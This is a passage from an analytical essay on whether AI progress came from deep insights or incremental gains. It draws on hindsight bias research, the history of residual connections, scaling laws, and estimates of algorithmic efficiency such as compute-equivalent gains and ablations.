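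Mandel tested the effect of hindsight with mock jurors, using simplified versions of real patent disputes. Each juror read about the field, the existing products and the problem an inventor was trying to solve. One group then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. Another group answered the same question after reading the same text with one extra sentence that revealed the invention.

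In one case, the inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching, and the solution was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. Among jurors who hadn't seen the invention, 34 percent called it obvious, compared with 71 percent of those who had. In the other case, a fishing lure made to taste salty by putting salt in the plastic, the figures were 23 and 54 percent. At the baseball rates, people judging a typical list of ten ideas would call six or seven of them non-obvious without hindsight and about three with it. Hindsight would therefore halve a count of insights even if everyone agreed on the facts.

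*Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias* (Zura, 2006), a patent lawyer's summary of the research, notes that jurors who called an invention obvious in hindsight were also more confident than jurors without hindsight. So a scorer's confidence doesn't show that they have avoided hindsight bias.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the jurors with hindsight were wrong. The wording of the question changed slightly, from whether a solution was obvious to whether this solution was. A juror who knows nothing about fishing lures also learns something from seeing how simple the answer is. In the real cases, two judges thought each invention obvious and two didn't, so it isn't clear which group of jurors was closer to the truth. The jurors also read only about a page on the problem and had little sense of what else the inventor might have tried. People who have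 worked in machine learning for years know many of the dead ends, so they may do better. Mandel's later data on real patent decisions slightly supported the idea that technical training helps.

To guard against hindsight, courts also look at outside signs that an invention wasn't obvious. *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (2020), a summary of the plow case by the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), explains that a court first establishes what already existed, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary person in the field was. The court may then consider commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and others' failure to find a solution. The US patent examiners' manual, in *716.01(a) Objective Evidence of Nonobviousness*, adds the skepticism of experts and requires examiners to consider such evidence when an applicant submits it in time.

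Some of these signs are much older than the patent system's current rules. In 1897 a federal appeals court upheld a patent on a change to the sewing machine that by then looked very simple. The judges were persuaded because manufacturers had employed large numbers of skilled mechanics for twenty years and none of them had thought of the change. One company later used it in more than nine million machines.

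Bloomberg Law's *Secondary Considerations in Pharmaceutical Patents* separates signs that exist before a patent (unmet need, failed attempts and skepticism) from signs that usually come later (praise, copying and commercial success). The earlier signs are more useful for scoring AI because they come from a time when people struggling with the problem didn't yet know the answer, while praise and success are partly products of hindsight.

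Unfortunately, the signs don't seem to fix jurors' intuitions. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) found that neither this kind of evidence nor a warning about hindsight cured the bias. Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* recommended splitting the decision so that people could think about the problem before learning the answer. That doesn't help with AI history, where every competent judge already knows the answer. But a scorer can still use the signs as evidence. Whether people tried and failed to solve a problem is a factual question, and answering it takes less intuition than deciding whether the solution was obvious.

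### Trying the test on residual connections

Residual connections are a good example of a breakthrough that looks almost too simple to count. In an ordinary network, each layer replaces its input x with a calculated result, F(x). With a residual connection, the layer outputs x + F(x), so it only has to learn what to change. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced them in December 2015. Nearly every large language model now uses residual connections, and AlphaGo Zero did too, so they help with a very wide range of problems.

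During training, an error signal travels backward through a network's layers, and each layer can weaken it. If every layer passes on 80 percent of the signal, less than one part in 60,000 remains after 50 layers (0.8^50), so the early layers get almost no information about how to improve. Adding a layer's input, x, to its output gives the signal a direct path around each calculation.

Researchers had long needed a way to train deep networks, but when He's paper appeared in 2015, they had known for only about a year about the problem that residual connections addressed most directly. The older problem was the fading signal, which Sepp Hochreiter described in a thesis in 1991. By 2015 researchers had other remedies for fading, such as better starting values for the parameters. The newer problem appeared even with those remedies. He and colleagues found that an ordinary network of 56 layers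 did worse than one of 20 layers, including on the images it had trained on, and they doubted that fading was the cause.

Other researchers' failure to find an idea is stronger evidence of its depth than how simple it looks in hindsight. VGG and GoogLeNet, the two best-known networks in the 2014 ImageNet competition, had 19 and 22 layers, and both needed special measures to train. The VGG team trained a shallower network first and used its parameters to initialize the deeper ones. The GoogLeNet team attached extra outputs partway through the network to strengthen the error signal. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues trained a network with 152 layers by adding the input of each small group of layers back to its output. Capable people with the same goal had been working around the difficulty of training deep networks and had not thought to do this.

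Expert skepticism adds little here, because experts had hardly any time to doubt the method. The team won the ImageNet competition with it, and the paper won the main award at a leading computer-vision conference the following June.

The best argument against counting residual networks as a deep insight is that somebody else had nearly the same idea. In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published highway networks, which also carry the input past each layer but use adjustable gates to control how much of it gets through. They adapted the gates from the LSTM, a network for sequences that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Schmidhuber has long argued that a residual network is just a highway network with its gates left open. Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote in their paper on residual networks that highway networks hadn't shown better accuracy at more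 than 100 layers.

The residual connection, x + F(x), is hard to call an obvious step given what people were doing in 2014. But the evidence fits a line of work from 1997 to 2015 about as well as it fits a single discovery in December 2015. It looks like one fairly large insight that several people reached in stages, the last of which was removing the gates used in earlier designs. A scorer who sees only the formula would probably miss most of this.

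### Too much credit for the winner

Hindsight can exaggerate an idea too. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down the others. Histories of AI are prone to this because they tend to go from one famous name to the next.

ResNet, short for residual network, for example, won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error of 3.6 percent, down by nearly half from the 2014 winner's 6.7 percent. That drop doesn't measure the effect of residual connections alone, because the winning entry also combined six networks and depended on batch normalization, a way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a steady scale, which two Google researchers had published earlier that year. When He and colleagues compared two 34-layer networks that differed in little except the connections,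 the error on a stricter measure fell from 28.5 to 25.0 percent, or by about an eighth. The connections made almost no difference in 18-layer networks, so the 34-layer comparison probably understates what they did at 152 layers.

Commercial success has a similar problem. The examiners' manual, in *716.01(c) Probative Value of Objective Evidence*, allows examiners to give success less weight if the patent owner has strong market power, because buyers may have had little choice. In AI, a method from a big lab gets more attention and computing power than the same method from a graduate student, which accounts for some of its later success. This is less of a concern for residual connections, since Microsoft's competitors adopted them freely.

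Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, which attracted a lot of interest in 2017, were meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They looked at least as much like a deep idea about vision as residual connections did. Researchers have mostly stopped using them, and few people scoring the debate would think to mention them. If capsules had worked at scale, they would now seem obviously deep.

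In 2008, Yudkowsky chose Bayes nets as an archetype of a deep insight. They were a reasonable choice, but language models make almost no direct use of them. He didn't give comparable praise to large, simple neural networks. So one of the people most interested in deep insights couldn't reliably predict which ones would drive the next fifteen years of progress. When he said after GPT-3 that reality had turned out far to his side, he already knew that a simple system could handle many domains, which makes it easy to find such a system in his earlier arguments.

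Hindsight affects the claim that progress was "only incremental" at least as much. 1a3orn's impression of the field and the reader's judgment that the transformer's key insight was very simple both came after the improvements had worked. Both may be right, but the sense that an idea was small or simple is weak evidence of how hard it was to find. Relying on it also carries a practical risk. According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), someone who finds nothing surprising in the past may, in the extreme, face a future full of surprises.

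Hindsight makes both "it was only incremental" and "it was obviously deep" less reliable as judgments, but that doesn't mean the truth is halfway between them. Better evidence comes from people who didn't yet know the answer. Some recorded forecasts, and others left failed attempts, such as the workarounds of 2014, that show what they didn't yet understand.

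## Whether "scaling works" is itself an insight

People who side with Hanson tend to cite the growth in computing power, since a bigger training run doesn't look much like an idea. But someone had to discover that a bigger run would produce a better model. If that discovery counts as an insight, it may be the largest since 2008, and some of the evidence cited for Hanson would support Yudkowsky instead.

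"Scaling works" can mean at least three things. One is that a larger network trained on more data does better. Another is that this improvement is predictable, so someone can measure small models and calculate how well a large one will do. The most ambitious is that scale is enough, meaning that a fairly simple existing method would reach human-level ability if made big enough.

### From a common belief to a formula

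By 2017 almost everyone in the field already believed that scale helps, but researchers lacked a way to say by how much. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, described the belief that scale helps as "widely believed". *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites work on language from as early as 2001 showing that more data helps.

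Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu took good existing systems for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained versions of each on increasingly large slices of its training data, starting at around 0.1 percent and roughly doubling each time, and searched for the model size that suited each slice. This took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In all four areas, the error fell along a power law as the amount of data grew.

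Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones were between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation the exponent was about −0.13, so 100 times more data would cut the error by about 45 percent, where an exponent of −0.5 would cut it by 90 percent. Better architectures lowered the error but didn't change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues wrote that advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany", while a lab has more control over its data and compute, so they recommended scale partly as a way to make progress without waiting for insights.

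At about the same time, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his account, clever techniques matter much less than about seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the data's quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two things that keep the numbers inside the network stable. Amodei dates the memo to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018, so he may be misremembering some details.

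The list leaves more room for ideas than it seems to. Much of that stability comes from batch normalization and residual connections, so anyone who takes it for granted is relying on insights other people had only a few years earlier.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claimed more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers have kept making the same mistake over 70 years of AI research. They build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the system. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the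 vocal tract, and neural networks with even less built-in knowledge then beat the older statistical methods.

Hanson and Yudkowsky can each claim part of Sutton's argument. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, which sounds like Hanson, but he also thinks people shouldn't try to put those contents in by hand, which was roughly Yudkowsky's objection to Cyc. Search and learning, the two methods Sutton believes can scale without limit, are about as general as an insight can get.

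Sutton offered no formula, but *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave several, including the small exponents for parameters and compute that later reviews quote. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the laws became influential more because of this range than because of the size of the exponents. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

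Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules, but said they had no solid theory of why the laws held. They also noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the trend to break at or before that point.

They also had part of the recipe wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, traced the error partly to the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Labs usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than the same model would have reached in a run planned to stop there.

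This contributed to advice that led labs to waste compute. Given 100 times more compute, a lab following Kaplan and colleagues would make its model about 30 times bigger and use only about 3 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow about 10 times. By then, labs had built models with up to 530 billion parameters, most of them trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, like GPT-3. The contradiction in the older formulas came from adding text too slowly, and with Kaplan's own exponents it nearly disappears if text grows as fast as the model. So labs that believed in scaling still had to learn how to divide compute between model size and text, and most of them did it badly for two years.

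### The case for counting it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls scaling an insight. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said researchers used to tinker with things and see what was interesting, and then "the scaling insight arrived." He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. He thinks the word "scaling" was powerful because it "informs people what to do". Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, which is almost the argument the Baidu researchers had made eight years earlier.

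"Scaling works" fits Yudkowsky's 2008 definition fairly well. The same recipe improved translation, arithmetic, question answering and programming, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. The advice to spend more also lowered costs, because a lab that followed it didn't have to design a new system for every task and could use small models to check whether a large one was worth paying for.

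Some evidence also comes from people who didn't yet know how things would turn out. The pseudonymous writer Gwern began the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020, just after GPT-3 came out. Gwern thought that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3 but didn't believe in it. In Gwern's terms, OpenAI held the strong scaling hypothesis, that once someone has a design that scales, training larger versions will produce more sophisticated behavior. DeepMind held a weak one, that researchers still had to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scaling it up.

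Five months after GPT-3, Gwern knew of no other dense model (one that uses every parameter for every token) with more than 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size. Even believers in scaling had doubts. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by around 100 billion parameters, and Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing". Patent examiners look for similar signs when they judge whether an invention was obvious.

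Some of this has more ordinary explanations. Gwern was judging DeepMind's beliefs from outside, and five months isn't long to plan, pay for and train an enormous model. Two models larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher, followed in 2021. Still, their arrival so soon suggests that the other labs could have built such models earlier and mainly needed to see one work.

Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. OpenAI gave away the same kind of secret by publishing GPT-3. So "scaling works" could be a very large insight and still have given its owner a lead of only a year or two, much as the audience member at Jane Street had warned.

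It is less clear whether "scaling works" was knowledge from the start. Gwern quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas were all there and that the field also needed data, compute and "conviction". But Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge, and a conviction can be a lucky guess. Amodei's memo was probably closer to a bet than to knowledge. The best date for the insight is 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling trends and GPT-3 continued them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected the trends to fail.

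### The case against

Hanson made a very similar claim in July 2011, the year before AlexNet. He wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously" (Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, p. 497). On the next page he predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from content and computing resources, with general architectural innovations as minor additions. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a more precise forecast in 1998. According to Gwern, Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on weak hardware and expected computers that could rival a human brain to become affordable in the 2020s.

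Hanson deserves more credit than Yudkowsky for "scale helps", which he had already published, but he didn't have the formula or the recipe. His remark was a generalization about past successes, and a lab couldn't have used it to choose which old method to enlarge or to predict how much it would improve. One of his examples of recent success was Watson, and someone who took his advice in 2011 might well have built a bigger Watson.

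Counting "scaling works" as a deep insight also does little to support the insight side, because its main practical consequence is to give an advantage to whoever can buy the most chips. A scorer can call it deep and still conclude that it made the brain in a basement less likely.

The most serious problem is that this way of counting finds an insight whatever happens, so it rules nothing out. If a new architecture had produced GPT-3, that would have been an insight. Since a bigger version of an old architecture produced it, the insight is that bigger versions work. If a thousand small fixes had done it, someone could say that the deep insight was to collect small fixes. One reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* made a similar complaint about both debaters, comparing them to astrologers, whose skill is to write things that readers will later interpret as correct predictions.

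This is a good reason to reject the renaming when someone does it after the fact, but a weaker reason to reject "scaling works" itself, because it implied definite predictions. Kaplan and colleagues could have been wrong about the next model, and DeepMind could have been right that simple methods would stall.

People who credit scaling can also relabel other kinds of progress as scaling. Labs now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program or a person rewards good results. Amodei considers this the same scaling as before. Sutskever told Patel that he "wouldn't even call it scaling", since the real question is whether a lab is using its compute productively. If every better use of compute counts as scaling, no result could count against the claim that scaling works either.

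### Whether scale is enough

Gwern argues for the most ambitious claim in terms of loss, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters and spaces are common lowers the loss to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. By the time the model's sentences start to make sense, the loss is about 2, compared with roughly 0.7 for people.

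The remaining errors are rare but difficult, such as describing a character as alive and then as dead ten sentences later. Getting every "he" and "she" right instead of guessing improves the average by less than 0.02 bits. To predict text as well as a person, a model would therefore have to get right nearly everything a person understands. Gwern accepted this logic but for years found it unconvincing, because the method might have needed more text than exists.

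The formulas don't settle this, because they predict loss rather than the abilities people care about. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in what a model can do. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. So the second claim, that scale helps predictably, is well supported for loss but much less so for the abilities that would make scale "enough".

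Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to promote scaling, doesn't think "scaling works" is itself an insight. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

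Patel raised a related objection with Amodei, paraphrasing Sutton's current view. A system that learned the way people do wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, so perhaps labs are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that these environments are meant to produce broad ability through varied practice, just as GPT-2 gained broad ability when OpenAI trained it on varied web text. He granted that models need trillions of tokens and people don't, and called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

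Models have kept improving quickly, which fits Amodei's view. But the labs have changed their methods while increasing their compute, so the improvement can't show that scale alone would have been enough.

### What the debaters would have said in 2008

If someone had asked Hanson in 2008 whether scale would be enough, he would probably have said that it helps a great deal and that a mind also needs an enormous amount of content. He would have been right about the content, but given his doubts about learning from raw data, he would probably have been surprised that a simple method could learn so much of it by predicting text.

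Yudkowsky's answer is easier to reconstruct, because the debate book includes a summary of his views on hardware by the researcher Kaj Sotala (pp. 523–524). Yudkowsky thought an AI could make a sudden leap just by getting more computing power, as a reactor can with more uranium, but that this depended on the algorithm. With a "sufficiently stupid algorithm", a few orders of magnitude more computing power would bring only a linear improvement.

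That is roughly how some of today's training behaves. Amodei says that scores on reinforcement-learning tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same amount to the score. By Yudkowsky's own standard, the labs have been running something like the stupid algorithm, and it has gone much further than he would have guessed. He wrote in 2013 that he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" (p. 628), though he couldn't rule out that a large organization would use huge amounts of hardware from the start. He had also suggested that a roughly human-level mind might run on a desktop computer from 1996 (p. 257).

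Yudkowsky has since replied that the heavy use of compute is "very much due to cognitive limitations of the researchers" and isn't a basic fact about computer science. 1a3orn parodies this as the claim that everyone is too stupid to program human-level AI on a 2008 computer. 1a3orn also asks why he would want international limits on huge clusters of chips if algorithms still mattered most, since limits would push people to look for better algorithms. But the two positions aren't really inconsistent, because if researchers aren't clever enough to do without the chips, losing them should slow the researchers down.

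Yudkowsky could be right about what is possible. People learn language from far less text than a model does, so a much more efficient method probably exists. But his forecast was about how AI would actually develop, which depended on the researchers working on it and their limitations. The reply is a weak defense of the forecast because it would fit any amount of compute that the labs ended up using. It would gain support if researchers kept finding ways to reach the same performance with far less compute, which people can measure.

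## Measuring an idea by the compute it saves

Yudkowsky defined an insight by the resources it saves, and for language models the main resource is compute. So a scorer can measure how much compute a new method needs to perform as well as an old one. If it needs half as much, the idea behind it was worth a doubling of compute, whether or not anyone would call it deep.

Measuring ideas by the compute they save avoids some of the argument over what to count, but the estimates differ widely. Anson Ho, who has worked on several of them, reviewed the field in 2026 for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The estimates' error bars ranged from a reduction in compute by a factor of about 1.1 each year to a factor of about 300.

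### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function of compute. If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, and the new method reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), then the new method's compute-equivalent gain at C is f(C). "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimizer, and the split between parameters and data.

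Suppose the old method needs 12 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and the new one needs 4 × 10^18. At C = 12 × 10^18, f(C) is 3. If the gain stays at 3 for larger runs, a lab that spends 12 × 10^18 FLOP on the new method reaches a loss that would have taken 36 × 10^18 with the old one. Researchers call that larger figure the lab's effective compute.

One can also train both methods with the same compute and use a scaling law to convert the difference in loss into compute. This makes small differences look large. With the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues, a 5 percent lower loss is worth about 2.8 times the compute, because (1/0.95)^(1/0.050) ≈ 2.8. A scorer might call the same idea a tweak or a breakthrough, depending on whether they look at the loss or the compute.

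Most published gains are the value of f at one chosen C, and they may not hold for larger or smaller runs. They also cover only half of Yudkowsky's definition, because they measure how much compute an idea saves on one task, usually predicting text, but not how wide a range of problems it helps with.

### Estimating the gain from old models

The first estimates were for image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented popular image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. But such comparisons depend heavily on the level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the required compute halved in 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and in 0.67 months at 88 percent. So they fitted one formula to all the models at once.

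Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for text. They collected more than 400 language models that somebody had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly news text. About 231 of them had a usable record of the loss, the date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues then took the Chinchilla law and replaced model size and data with "effective" versions that grow with time:

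L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly rates of improvement, both estimated from the data. In words, a 2020 network does as well as a 2015 network that is bigger and trained on more text. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

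The formula has no term for ideas. It counts any improvement over time that more parameters and more data don't explain as the result of better methods. This includes gains from cleaner training text, which Ho and colleagues couldn't separate from gains from better use of the same text.

They tried about 90 versions of the formula. In the one they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave their best-known number, a gain of about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

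The 22,000 figure is much less certain than the halving time, because errors in the halving time compound. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a total gain of about 190 times, and 4.5 months gives about 17 million. Ho and colleagues called their extrapolation naive and pointed out that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times. They had little chance of observing one, since almost nobody was training huge language models in 2014.

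Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer by letting their formula assign a lower loss to the 103 transformers than to the 127 other models. The part of the loss that better training can remove was 4.6 percent lower for transformers, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Kaplan's exponent would give a gain of only about 2.6 times. Their fitted curves are flatter than Kaplan's, so the same improvement in loss takes more compute.

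On a logarithmic scale, a 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. At the ends of the interval, the share would be 12 or 38 percent. This is a lot for one idea, but even at 38 percent, most of the gain came from everything else.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year, but some have better methods than others, and a lab decides how much to train partly by how well its methods work. Suppose a lab with excellent methods can beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and stops there. A small training set then appears to do as well as a large one, and anyone who fits the formula will conclude that data hardly helps. Because losses did fall over the years, they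 will attribute the improvement to the date instead.

There is some evidence of this. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent for data, β, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so Whitfill's first rough estimate was that they had overstated the rate by a factor of nine. If that were true of the whole rate, the 22,000 would fall to about 3.

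Whitfill didn't put much weight on this figure, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The bias could also go the other way, since the labs with the most data may also have the best methods. But in the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the paper. The 2024 estimate is still good evidence that methods improved, though poor evidence of how much they improved.

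### Removing one part at a time

An experiment avoids Whitfill's problem, because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one newer part with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor, but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

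| Change | What the part does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block's calculation instead of after it | Keeps the numbers in the network to a reasonable scale | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms numbers inside each block | 1.17 |
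| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Normalizes with less calculation | 1.09 |
| Newer instead of older learning-rate schedules | Sets how far the parameters move at each stage | under 1.05 |

All of these are below 2. The gain from RMSNorm was only 9 percent. Moving the normalization to a different place in the network produced a far larger gain, though it sounds like a smaller idea.

Gundlach and colleagues then changed several parts together, building a "Retro Transformer" with older versions of four parts. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The predicted gain from multiplying the separate gains was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

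Gains don't multiply when parts depend on each other. Suppose two parts help only when a network has both, and together they halve the compute needed. Removing either one loses the whole benefit, so each ablation shows a gain of 2. Multiplying these gives 4, but the real gain is 2. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Ablations can also understate gains. If two parts do the same job, removing either one does no harm while the other remains, so both look useless.

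This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up progress idea by idea. In these experiments, nearly all of the gap between the predicted and measured gains came from the small changes. The step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer gave a gain of about 6 times by either the predicted figures (21.7/3.55) or the measured ones (7.9/1.33). This suggests that adding up the gains from small improvements overstates their combined effect.

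But even this depends on how one reads the compute off the graph. The figures come from curves fitted to many runs. If Gundlach and colleagues had used individual runs instead, the small changes would cut compute by a factor of 2.7, and the whole step from the LSTM would cut it by a factor of 5.9. The small changes would then account for slightly more than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. So the same experiments can make either the one big idea or the four small ones look more important, at least for tiny models.

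The gains measured in the ablations also fell far short of 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens, but the total was still only about 76 times. They attribute most of the gap to gains that grow with compute.

Some of those borrowed estimates are doubtful too. They say mixtures of experts reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a factor of more than 7. The team, at Ant Group, trained over 300 models to find the best design, then built one that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched an ordinary model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Both figures could be right, because Gundlach and colleagues covered only the period up to 2023, and people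 have since learned to use many more experts. A scorer then has to decide whether to credit the increase from 2 to 7 to the original idea or count it as a new one.

### Weak baselines

A measured gain also depends on how well the researcher set up the old method, and inventors of new methods don't always tune the old one carefully. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked this for optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Inventors of new optimizers had often reported that theirs were twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives equally carefully, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

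None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models the advantage was only about 1.1 times. Many older comparisons copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 paper. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing just one of these settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast. So the reported doubling was often due only to a poorly chosen learning rate for AdamW.

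Hardly anyone would call a better learning rate an insight, though it saves as much compute as some ideas that people list as insights. The learning rate's effect also casts some doubt on the gains in the table. Gundlach and colleagues retuned it for each version but acknowledge that better settings might exist, especially for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale.

### Amodei's multipliers

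Academic researchers can only test methods they know about. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described what the labs find internally. He wrote that every leading company regularly discovers "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. A 2020 paper from his team had estimated the overall gain at a factor of 1.68 a year, and he guessed that it had risen to about 4.

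A lab could improve at a rate of fourfold a year with seven or eight small gains a year, two medium ones a year, or one large gain every 20 months. Amodei didn't say how often each size came up, so his description fits either side of the old debate. But if the "very large" gains he described are real, they count against the idea that labs find only small ones.

He had a reason to stress a fast, steady trend. He was arguing for export controls on chips, and the figure of 4 times a year helped him present the low cost of DeepSeek's V3 model as normal progress. But he also runs a lab and has seen far more training runs than his critics.

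### Double counting

One of those critics is Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that Ho's and Amodei's rates are both misleading. He thinks Ho's rate comes mostly from gains that grow with compute, and that Amodei's probably counts some savings twice. His overview of the field sorts the progress into five categories.

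When most people think of algorithmic progress, they imagine improvements to the core learning method. Byrnes thinks the transformer was a very important idea, but that everything in this category since 2018 has improved efficiency by perhaps 10 times in total, or about 30 percent a year. Engineering for a particular set of chips is a separate category. It can save a lot of compute compared with a sloppy first attempt, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. The other categories are methods for handling long texts, better training data, and changes such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alter what a model can do and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

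Byrnes suspects that the double counting is in the engineering. Suppose a lab keeps its chips 60 percent busy and then buys many more of them. The chips now spend more time waiting for each other, so the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The lab could call this a multiplier of 1.5. But multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips counts the improvement twice, because using the number of chips to measure growth in compute already assumes that they are as busy as before.

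One of Byrnes's readers collected published figures that are consistent with this account. Training runs used about 30 percent of the chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and between 38 and 55 percent in 2024. Engineers did an enormous amount of work in those years, and most of it only kept the percentage from falling as the clusters grew.

Byrnes is less convincing about the total. He takes Amodei's account to imply a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years. But as another reader objected, Amodei offered 4 times a year only as the current rate. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 times a year over seven years, the total gain would be around 800 times. That is still far more than the 10 times that Byrnes allows for the core method.

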